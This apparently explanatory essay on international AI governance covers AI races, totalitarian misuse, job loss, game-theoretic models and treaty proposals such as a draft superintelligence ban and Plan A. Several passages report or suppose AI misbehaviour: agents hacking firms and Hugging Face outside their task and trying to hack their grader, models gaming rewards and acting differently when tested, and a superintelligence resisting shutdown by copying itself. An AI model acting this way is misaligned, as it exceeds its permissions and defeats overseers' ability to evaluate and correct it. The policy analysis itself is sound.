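# AI arms races, totalitarian misuse and job loss: the case for international norms and institutions

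## Three risks that cross borders, and the means states have to manage them

AI governance steers how people build and use artificial intelligence through laws, shared expectations and organisations. Much of it happens inside countries. A government can write its own safety rules for self-driving cars, and they work tolerably well even if neighbouring countries write different ones. Separate national rules are poorly suited to some dangers. Three of them are rivalry between the states that build AI, rulers using AI against their own populations, and large-scale job loss.

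An AI race is a competition in which states or companies speed up AI development for fear that a rival will get ahead. It is an arms race when the aim is military advantage. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that a halt in the United States would benefit China. In support, it pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts the exchange.

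Totalitarian misuse is rulers' use of AI to watch, censor, predict and punish a whole population, or to seize and keep power without needing many people's cooperation. In *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (Bullock, Chen and colleagues), the political scientist Allan Dafoe mentions software that turns video of a pedestrian square into a record of who was there, when, and what they were doing. Without such software, a secret police force needs many officers and informers to learn the same things.

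Labour displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or wages because AI does work that employers used to pay people to do. The machine calculator, an old and small example from the same chapter, replaced the people whose job was to do sums. It also made other mathematical skills more valuable, so even in this case the overall effect on workers is not obvious.

As of early December 2026, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier AI, come almost entirely from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (roughly, "Why are American models ahead again?"), the entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) reviews the latest index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon score 62 each. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and ranks twelfth. It ranked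 fourth under the old version of the tests, which Artificial Analysis revised in late October to add real software engineering, scientific research tasks and harder reasoning. Qi thinks the new version is fairer, since what matters now is whether a model can work alone for long periods on difficult problems.

Other estimates of the gap vary widely. In September, Volz and Metz's *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (2026) put the usual Western estimate at about six months, with computer chips as the clearest American advantage. That same month, Chan and Castillo's *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) described the lead as shrinking fast. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet China Daily, gave a performance gap of around 3 percent, the smallest on record. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models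 may fall behind* (2026) described a lag of up to nine months. Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) counts companies instead, finding three American champions against dozens of strong Chinese contenders. All of these put the United States ahead, but they disagree about whether the lead is narrow or widening, partly because they use different tests.

### Where the grouping comes from

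*AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda by Dafoe, lists all three dangers in its abstract. It names labour displacement, reinforced totalitarianism and an AI race that sacrifices safety, along with inequality, a global market controlled by a few firms, and shifts in national power. Dafoe has worked on these problems both as an academic and inside one of the companies in the race. He was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI and later, according to his introduction on the 80,000 Hours podcast, became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

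The agenda picks out four possible sources of catastrophe from the long list: robust totalitarianism, deliberate or inadvertent war between great powers, superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values, and "value erosion", in which competitors keep giving up things they care about to stay in the contest. Job loss is not among the four. The agenda deliberately concentrates on extreme risks, and cautions that this focus does not necessarily mean they are likely.

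In the later chapter, Dafoe rearranged the material into four clusters. The first now combines inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism, and the others are great-power war, the control and alignment of AI together with political order, and value erosion. He groups job loss with dictatorship because he sees a causal link between them. For about two hundred years, he suggests, rich and powerful countries have needed educated, free and reasonably contented citizens to do the work. If AI does that work instead, as well as the surveillance and policing, a government needs its people less. Dafoe offers this as a hypothesis, but if it holds, a country cannot treat mass unemployment as a purely economic matter.

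The race contributes to most of the risk clusters rather than forming its own, because it raises the chance of war and tempts developers to cut corners on safety. Dafoe is wary of the phrase "AI arms race", since most of what governments do under that heading concerns supply chains, industry, scientific capacity and prestige. Weapons are only a small part of it, so "AI race" is the better general term.

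### Why one government may not be enough

An externality is a harm or benefit to people other than those who caused it. Within a country, the government can tax, fine or forbid activities that cause harmful externalities. Self-driving cars are a relatively easy case because the harm falls on other road users, who are under the same traffic agency as the cars, and that agency already has most of the powers and knowledge it needs. Dafoe proposes asking of any new problem whether some institution covers its territory and subject matter and has the legitimacy, competence and influence to deal with it.

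Countries are poorly equipped to manage risks that cross borders because no higher authority can make and enforce laws for them. Specialists in international relations call this condition anarchy. It makes public goods hard to supply. A public good benefits everyone whether or not they helped to pay for it, so each country is tempted to let others pay. Protection from pandemics is one example, and the world's patchy record of providing it is plausibly a result of anarchy. Safety from an AI catastrophe would be another public good.

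The arms race is the risk that most clearly affects every country. If an American or Chinese laboratory lost control of a very powerful system, Brazilians would be in danger even if Brazil had built no such system. Roussel and colleagues therefore treat loss of control as a public cost, which falls on both the developer and its rival. Minor losses of control have already happened. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked three firms as well as Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The European Commission may open formal investigations as early as December, with possible fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales, in what Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes as the first test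 of the bloc's AI rules. The case is evidence that AI accidents affect outsiders, and that a government can sometimes regulate foreign companies without a treaty if they want to sell in its market. The Commission has no comparable power over a secret military project.

Totalitarian misuse is harder to class as a cross-border risk, because most of its victims live under the government that commits it. It spreads across borders through trade. Digital products cost a great deal to develop and very little to copy, so a company with a good facial recognition system can supply it cheaply to another police force. A country that bans such systems at home does nothing for people abroad unless it also bans their export, and an export ban achieves little if producers elsewhere supply the same buyers.

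An old objection to going further and policing how other states treat their own citizens is that great powers can use the argument about spillovers to keep smaller states in line. Metternich, the Austrian statesman, used it that way in the nineteenth century. According to a historian's summary repeated in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), he justified supervising the Italian states on the grounds that a wrong step in one country's internal affairs can disturb its neighbours, so the great powers have a duty to prevent it.

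The difficulty with labour displacement is paying for support. If a government taxes the companies that profit from automation so that it can support and retrain people who lost their jobs, those companies may move their profits or their next investment to countries with lower taxes. Other governments may then cut their own rates, until none can afford the support. In his agenda, Dafoe raises this possibility of "AI capital flight" and asks whether countries could negotiate and enforce a global tax system to prevent it. He also asks whether the fear is misplaced, since AI assets may turn out to be tied to their territory. A finished data centre, for example, is hard to move. Countries with no AI industry face a separate risk. If a few foreign firms take most of the income, a government may have to support the unemployed without having the companies it would need to tax within its borders.

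### From norms to institutions

Dafoe lists the available remedies in order from the least explicit and formal to the most. Two countries, a group of countries, or the whole world can adopt them.

Norms, the least formal of these means, are shared expectations about conduct that have no binding legal force. Conveniently, they can develop without a signed agreement. The standard example is the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945. But norms tend to be crude, and states can settle on the wrong ones. Custom sometimes becomes law, but the agenda expects such law to have little effect on great powers, because they recognise no common court.

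The next means are agreements, or "soft law", in which governments write down their intentions without binding themselves, followed by treaties, which bind the states that join them under international law. Both can specify what counts as compliance and what happens to a state that doesn't comply. The extra precision makes them more effective but harder to reach. The agenda suggests studying successes such as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union.

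At the top are institutions, standing bodies with staff. The World Trade Organization is the model here. Such a body can settle unclear cases, check compliance, help along the next negotiation and sometimes enforce the rules. Institutions themselves vary a good deal in strength:

- an agency that only sets safety standards, so that everyone knows what compliance means;
- one that also checks and rules on violations, after which member states may impose sanctions;
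- one strong enough to enforce the rules itself;
- one that takes the dangerous technology into its own hands, as American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946, without success.

Dafoe expects cooperation often to start with norms, move on to weak treaties between two countries or within a region, and end in institutions. He guessed that this is easier under six conditions: states see a strong common interest, trust one another in other matters, agree on what counts as compliance, can check it quickly and in public, lose little if they are cheated, and gain little by cheating. In 2018 he thought AI did poorly on the last four, with some hope on the first two. One reason for hope was that relations between China and the West seemed to him fairly cooperative by the standards of earlier arms races. That reason is weaker now, because his later chapter describes the two sides separating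 their chip supplies and their research, and Volz and Metz found deep mutual suspicion on the eve of the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

### The security dilemma as a game

Suspicion of this kind does not require a villain. Jervis gave the classic account of the security dilemma, a situation in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. A nervous householder who puts bars on the windows frightens nobody but burglars. States have few such options. Britain before the First World War needed a navy big enough to protect its shipping, and any navy that could do that could also raid German trade and cut off German colonies. Germany built a fleet, which Britain read as a weapon aimed at itself. (Britain was right about that, Jervis adds. What the British tended to miss was how their own ships looked from Germany.)

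An arms race can be modelled as a game in which two states each choose between restraint and racing, without knowing what the other will do. Higher numbers are better for the state concerned. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| What the two states do | Payoffs with no shared danger | Payoffs when any racing costs both states 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races, the other restrains | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2 for the racer, −1 for the other |
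| Both race | 2 each | 0 each |

In the column with no shared danger, a state gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing if its rival restrains. If the rival races, it gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, so both states race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both restrained. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the states play only once, a promise to restrain is not credible, because each state does better by breaking it whatever the other does.

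The other column adds a risk of catastrophe for both states if either races. If its rival restrains itself, a state gets 3 by restraining and 2 by racing, so it restrains. If its rival races, it gets −1 by restraining and 0 by racing, so it races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither state gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who all eat well if they trap a stag together but lose it if one of them runs off after a rabbit. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls it a "trust dilemma" and argues that a race to superintelligence has this form.

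A state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1, on average and racing is worth 2p, so restraint is worth more when p is above one half. If the shared cost is c instead of 2, the threshold is 1/c. With a cost of 4, a state should hold back if it sees even slightly more than a one in four chance that the other will. With a cost of 1 or less, no amount of trust is enough and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement, could work even if it were far from perfect.

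The table's assumption that the danger is the same whether one state races or two is somewhat questionable. It means that stopping alone makes a state no safer. If a second racer made the catastrophe noticeably more likely, a frightened enough state would stop without waiting for the other. The more elaborate model in Roussel and colleagues allows for that.

The result also depends on what governments believe, and those beliefs can be odd. Jervis found a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. It covers what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but not if neither did, and concludes that Britain should build. Katzke and Futerman give a more careful example of how fear of a rival can outweigh fear of the technology. Suppose American leaders see a 10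 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they hold back, which they consider equally disastrous. They will build it because they see holding back as the greater risk.

Four views about what to do rest on different interpretations of this situation. Supporters of a binding international limit on advanced AI believe that the shared harm is large and that rivals can build enough confidence to stop together. Those who want democracies to keep their lead, and to deter rivals from overtaking them, worry most about a state holding back while an authoritarian power races on. Advocates of broad multilateral institutions focus on the many countries that a two-player game leaves out, and want them to share AI's benefits and have a say in its rules. Opponents of strong international controls doubt that the danger is so great,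 or think the controls would be unworkable or dangerous themselves. Much of the dispute is about questions of fact: whether rivalry really makes AI more dangerous, whether AI strengthens authoritarian rule and outside rules can do anything about it, whether job losses will outgrow national remedies, and whether hostile states can verify and enforce a limit. There is also a short diplomatic record to judge by: the US-China understandings of autumn 2026 and the long talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

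## The case for a binding international limit on advanced AI

Supporters of a binding limit think that even the winner of a race to superintelligence could end up worse off, because nobody yet knows how to control such a system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes this danger alongside two that any arms race carries: a state may lose the race, and the race may start a war.

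The simplest risk of racing is losing. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. The authors direct this warning mainly at Washington because they doubt that China is racing yet and fear that American talk of a race could push it into one.

An AI arms race makes war more likely in several ways. Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a nuclear power that is falling behind may be tempted to let machines make launch decisions. Rivals can count each other's planes and missiles, but they can't be sure how capable each other's AI systems are, so both might enter a confrontation expecting to win. A state that sees its rival about to pull far ahead might also attack while it still can. Rendall and colleagues are cautious about this last scenario, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because it is hard to imagine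 one nuclear power bombing another's data centres over apparently harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, so a state might take a similar risk over AI.

The argument about losing control has four premises:

1. Developers may build superintelligence within a few decades or sooner, and AI that improves AI could make the last stretch very quick.
2. Nobody knows how to ensure that such a system pursues the goals its makers intend. Researchers call this the alignment problem.
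3. People could not stop a superintelligence with other goals. Almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off, and it could copy itself elsewhere or talk people out of trying.
4. Racing makes failure more likely. It leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and lets the least cautious developer set the risk for everyone.

The conclusion depends on the second premise, that developers do not know how to align a superintelligence. Without it, fear of being overtaken is a reason to speed up, and fear of war is a reason for hotlines and ordinary arms control. If developers knew how to align a superintelligence, the first state to build one would gain a real advantage. The alignment problem turns the race from a Prisoner's Dilemma into something closer to a Stag Hunt, where each side would prefer to stop if the other did.

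There is some evidence for the fear that power-seeking AI could threaten human survival. Current AI systems sometimes knowingly break rules in pursuit of the rewards that training taught them to seek. They can also often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, which makes good test results less reassuring. This behaviour shows that present methods of training and testing AI are unreliable, but it is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which nobody has observed. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 40 percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though a survey only records opinions. They quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to human survival or that it is no threat. They reply that when the possible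 loss is this large, even people who think the fears are probably unfounded should act on them.

The reasons not to race support a binding limit only if the limit would last. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would, because they expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, whatever governments have agreed about large data centres. They put more hope in shared safety research, and point out that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It is therefore possible to accept all three dangers and still reject a treaty, so supporters of a treaty have to explain how it would stay effective as algorithms improve.

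### A draft treaty, term by term

The most detailed attempt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation whose staff want to prevent superintelligence until researchers can make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses and say they are not experts in international law.

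The United States and China lead the coalition and are initially the only members of its Executive Council. The council acts by consensus, so each has a veto. A technical body does the daily work. In an emergency it can tighten or loosen the limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Other states can join the coalition and make suggestions, but they cannot vote, even on amendments.

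As the draft is worded, either power could block a surprise inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, because the council must approve all such inspections. This gap would leave the other power to rely on its intelligence services, which the draft allows, and, as a last resort, on force.

**Training limits.** Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations used, called floating-point operations (FLOP).

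| Size of the training run, in operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report with code and data, written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

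The ban's threshold is below the amount of computation companies had already used to train some models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had exceeded the threshold by then. They would prefer to limit a model's abilities rather than the computation used to train it. But nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training, and a mistake might be irreversible, so they set the threshold low.

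**Research.** A limit on computation alone would not last because algorithms keep improving, a concern Rendall and colleagues share. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 advanced chips unmonitored. If the trend continued, keeping the same protection would mean lowering that allowance to about five chips after one year and two after the next. By the third year, inspectors would have to monitor single chips. Sudden jumps are worse because they give little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed about sevenfold.

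The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. The technical body decides which research members must forbid and which they need only monitor. Members may not fund, teach or publish forbidden research. The closest precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it.

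This answers Rendall and colleagues only in part, because a research ban could slow the leak a good deal without stopping it. Perhaps 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, few enough for governments to keep in touch with many of them. But Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of theorists with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

Within 120 days, members must move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The threshold fits the training limits because, under realistic but optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 of them reaches 10²⁴ in under three hours. Owners keep their chips and factories can keep making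 them, but officials track each new chip until it is installed in a monitored facility. Later sections on verification examine the inspectors' main task, which is to tell training from the ordinary running of finished models.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has not stopped India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from getting the bomb. Scher and colleagues think the world could not safely allow even one such exception for superintelligence, so the agreement they propose is much harsher on non-members. Members would by default refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines, though non-members could still rent monitored computing power. If a country appeared to be building superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but could go on to sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The other members would promise not to treat a justified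 attack as aggression. A country leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it would remain a possible target afterwards.

In practice the treaty would bind countries that never signed it. Its supporters defend this by arguing that a superintelligence built anywhere endangers everyone. Anyone who rejects that premise will see two great powers claiming a right to bomb computers in other countries.

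Under the treaty, people could keep using the AI models that exist when it takes effect. They could also train small models freely and do research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling. Scher and colleagues think a halt would also help against mass unemployment and AI-assisted repression, and suggest governments might insist on progress with both before lifting it. But because existing models would stay in use, the treaty would do nothing about the surveillance or job losses they already make possible.

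### How long to stop, and where

The draft has no end date. It allows for a halt that might last decades, until alignment researchers have years of success behind them and broadly agree that their methods work. The reason given is that alignment may allow only one real test. Developers can find and correct their mistakes while AI is too weak to take over. Once it is strong enough, they can't undo a mistake, so methods that worked on weaker systems have to work on the stronger one at the first attempt.

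In a 2026 revision of the paper, Scher and colleagues are more open about the drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse some of the new powers. They accept that a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they would not count on it being enough.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, favours a limit with an end date. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a detailed scenario that its *AI 2040* describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. AI keeps improving under joint rules until 2035, when development pauses at the level of top human experts. Development resumes in 2040,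 after five more years of safety work. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the plan's reasoning as the belief that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

The two proposals differ most over where to stop. Scher and colleagues want to halt before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research. Plan A goes well past that point, since the top human experts presumably include AI researchers. *A short summary of AI 2040* says that a complete and permanent pause, which it calls Plan S, has serious limitations, and it prefers a slowdown that continues research on aligning and controlling AI. For Scher and colleagues, Plan A stops too late, because human-level systems may themselves be unaligned or unable to solve the alignment problem in time.

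They also differ over enforcement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the plan, calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's linchpin. The regime has no central authority like the draft treaty's council. Each country would regulate its own companies while all the others could check, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) explain in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of their interview with Kokotajlo. The agreement would begin with the two great powers and eventually include every country that has a major AI programme or controls part of the chip supply chain.

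Plan A's most original feature is a way to reverse the growth in computing power that it allows. Each side would hold a switch that disables data centres the other has built since the deal. Or each could build its new ones abroad, the Americans in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. If the agreement broke down, both sides would return to roughly the computing power they had when they signed, which makes signing less risky. This would not erase what researchers had learned, though, and by 2035 they would know how to build AI as good as the best human experts.

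The plan has also drawn criticism from accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. Semafor reports that they dismissed the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group is "not exactly de-growthers" and that people can enjoy AI's benefits only if they avoid the risks.

Both proposals assume that governments act in time, which is a serious difficulty for the draft treaty. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing AI was not obviously capable of doing much to advance superintelligence research. Once AI can do so, limits on training are not enough, and inspectors also have to control what people do with finished models, which is far more intrusive. About a year later, Rendall and colleagues wrote that AI coding agents already had a crucial role in AI engineering. The treaty's terms, which seemed adequate in 2025, may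 therefore already be too loose.

### Three kinds of international control

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) places proposals like these in a wider comparison of three designs that states could deliberately adopt. The likely alternative is that one state or company gets so far ahead that it can dictate terms.

Under a non-proliferation regime, a few powers keep the most advanced AI, agree on rules for using it and stop it from spreading. Other countries receive something in return, such as access to AI services over the internet. This approach follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Great powers find such regimes easy to accept because the rules preserve their advantage and require little inspection of what they do at home. For the same reasons, such a regime does little about a race between the United States and China.

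A club of the leading powers could be enough if its members eventually lost interest in developing more advanced AI, as the United States and the Soviet Union partly lost interest in building more nuclear weapons. Once each could retaliate after any attack, one more warhead added little to its security, and the two could agree to cut their numbers. But if every improvement in AI remains worth some extra risk, the club's members will keep taking risks.

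The draft treaty and Plan A both propose verified limits, which bind the leading powers too. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a government considering any such scheme would ask how quickly others could discover a violation, how long a violator would need to gain a decisive advantage, and whether anyone could stop it in between. The government would also ask where it would stand if the agreement collapsed, and how to get from the present situation to the agreement. Plan A's switches address the question about collapse.

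They also expect simple bans to work better than rules that separate good computing from bad. The flat prohibition above 10²⁴ operations is a simple ban, but the list of approved techniques below that line and the exemptions above it would invite the disputes they warn about. Limits are easiest to agree on before anyone has a large lead, because the leader gives up the most. American companies now make nearly all frontier AI, so the United States would be the harder party to compensate.

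The last design is an international monopoly, in which only one body holds the dangerous technology. The United States proposed this for atomic energy in 1946. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which set out the plan, concluded unanimously that inspection alone offered "no prospect of security", partly for technical reasons and partly because rival nations would be inspecting one another. It recommended that an international authority control the world's uranium and thorium, including the mines. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June, adding punishments that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, partly because it would have let the Americans keep their bombs while the system was being set up, and the talks failed.

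An AI monopoly would control the supply of advanced chips as the atomic authority would have controlled uranium. Emery-Xu and colleagues say this would make inspection easier, because inspectors would not need to know what each country was doing with its data centres if none were large enough to matter. The drawback is that a world body would hold enormous power, and it might abuse that power or be captured by a state. One safeguard they suggest, similar to Plan A's data centres abroad, is to put the monopoly's machines where any major power could destroy them. They do not choose among the three options, saying it is too early to know which is most feasible.

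### Would great powers give up a weapon they cannot replace?

The hardest objection to verified limits is historical. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

The apparent exceptions are weak. The major powers that signed the Biological Weapons Convention already had nuclear weapons, and British analysts thought biological weapons would add a "negligible" deterrent compared with a hydrogen bomb. The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned the deployment of nuclear weapons in orbit, where few people thought they would be useful, but did not restrict their development. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences that barely worked,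 and the United States withdrew when they began to look practical.

Scher and colleagues do not directly address this objection, but the precedents behind their draft offer a partial answer. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the leading navies scrap dozens of their largest warships. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads. In both cases, great powers gave up large numbers of weapons that were central to their military strength. However, they did not give up those weapons entirely. The navies still had battleships, and START allowed each side 6,000 deployed warheads. The draft treaty would instead have both powers stop before they developed a technology at all.

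A better reply draws on Emery-Xu and colleagues' own explanation of the ban on biological weapons: states had a substitute, and they had little use for germs that could harm the side that released them. An uncontrollable AI has the same defect on a far larger scale. A government that believed this would not be giving up a weapon by signing, so the historical pattern would not apply.

The reply is sound, but it depends on leaders accepting the premise about alignment, and it covers only AI that can't be controlled. Nobody knows at what point control fails, so a cautious limit has to be set well below it. Much of the AI between the limit and that point would be controllable and useful to armies. Governments would have to give that up too, without a substitute like the hydrogen bomb. Supporters of a limit have not answered this part of the objection, which gets stronger the lower they set the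 limit.

The immediate obstacle to a binding limit is a lack of political will. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that there was none for the agreement they proposed, and suggested starting with small steps such as a US–China hotline and a joint declaration. Some people in the industry now also seem to want a way to slow AI development. In an open letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does an increasing share of the work of building its successors.

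The letter is a request for the means to slow down, so a person could sign it without favouring a halt today, the draft treaty's thresholds or Plan A's dates. It addresses only one of the two governments that would have to agree, and that government is reluctant. Rendall and colleagues count the Trump administration among the critics who oppose AI regulation for fear of losing ground to competitors.

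## The case for keeping a democratic lead, and for deterrence

Some people who take the dangers of an AI race seriously still want democracies to win it. They think the worst outcome is an authoritarian state winning, because it could dominate its rivals and make its own rule very hard to end. They want the United States and its allies to stay ahead, use some of the time that lead gives them to make AI safer, and negotiate with China from a position of strength.

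Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this view in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and would then speed up its own development and give its owner a decisive military advantage. He expected the US government to take charge of the effort, as it had with the atomic bomb, and he wanted AI companies to guard their secrets much better against Chinese spies. He argued that a country would need a comfortable lead to be able to slow down for safety at the critical moment. He had little hope of a treaty, because a small secret advance might be enough to win.

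That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AI at least as capable as people at every mental task. The Trump administration shares the goal of staying ahead but has left most of the work to private companies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it proposed removing rules that slow American developers and selling American chips and models abroad so that other countries would build on them. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Trump has also dismissed calls for new regulation.

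### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants democracies to keep their lead in AI and also wants AI to be regulated. He has explained why in a series of essays in 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the January essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

The argument starts from the prediction that AI will soon amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines such a country with 100 million inhabitants, of whom ten million could work on military strategy, ten million on making drones, and so on. He thinks a state whose AI was three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

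He then argues that it matters a great deal who gets there first, because AI could free a dictator from depending on soldiers and police who might refuse orders. Dafoe also raises this possibility. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, adds that China is the only other country with well-funded, talented frontier laboratories, so the Chinese Communist Party is the likely beneficiary if American companies lose the lead.

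The last step in the argument is that a lead makes AI safer. When two countries are nearly level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic thinks a large lead would relieve that pressure and give Washington more influence over safety in China. It points out that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test using a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

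Those figures are a reason to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that a bigger lead would make American companies more careful. American companies also race one another, and Amodei writes that they are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A two-year lead over China would leave them just as close to one another, so his argument also needs domestic law.

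### How large a lead?

Anthropic gives a figure for the lead, 12 to 24 months by 2028, although critics complain that nobody defines "leading". It also describes the competition as a contest with no finish line, on four fronts: the ability of the models, their use at home, their spread abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. Anthropic accepts that China could trail in model ability and still gain an overall advantage by deploying slightly weaker models faster. This makes it hard to say when a lead would be large enough.

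The lead is better judged by what it is for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time for alignment research. Several of the estimates in the first section put China six to nine months behind. If American companies took an extra year and Chinese companies kept to their present pace, China would end up three to six months ahead.

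But AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have less capable American models to build on. One way to build on those models is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. If each month of American delay also held China back by half a month, American companies could delay for fourteen months before losing a seven-month lead.

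The figure of one half is only an illustration, but it shows an awkward trade-off in stopping distillation, as Amodei wants to do. Stopping it should widen the lead, but would also make Chinese progress more independent, so each month of American delay would use up more of that lead.

### What pacing would require

Amodei called for a slowdown in September because of two developments. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

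He proposed that frontier companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and companies agree on safety standards and a limit to the speed of progress, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. His November essay turns the domestic part into five principles for American law, which Stanton describes:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
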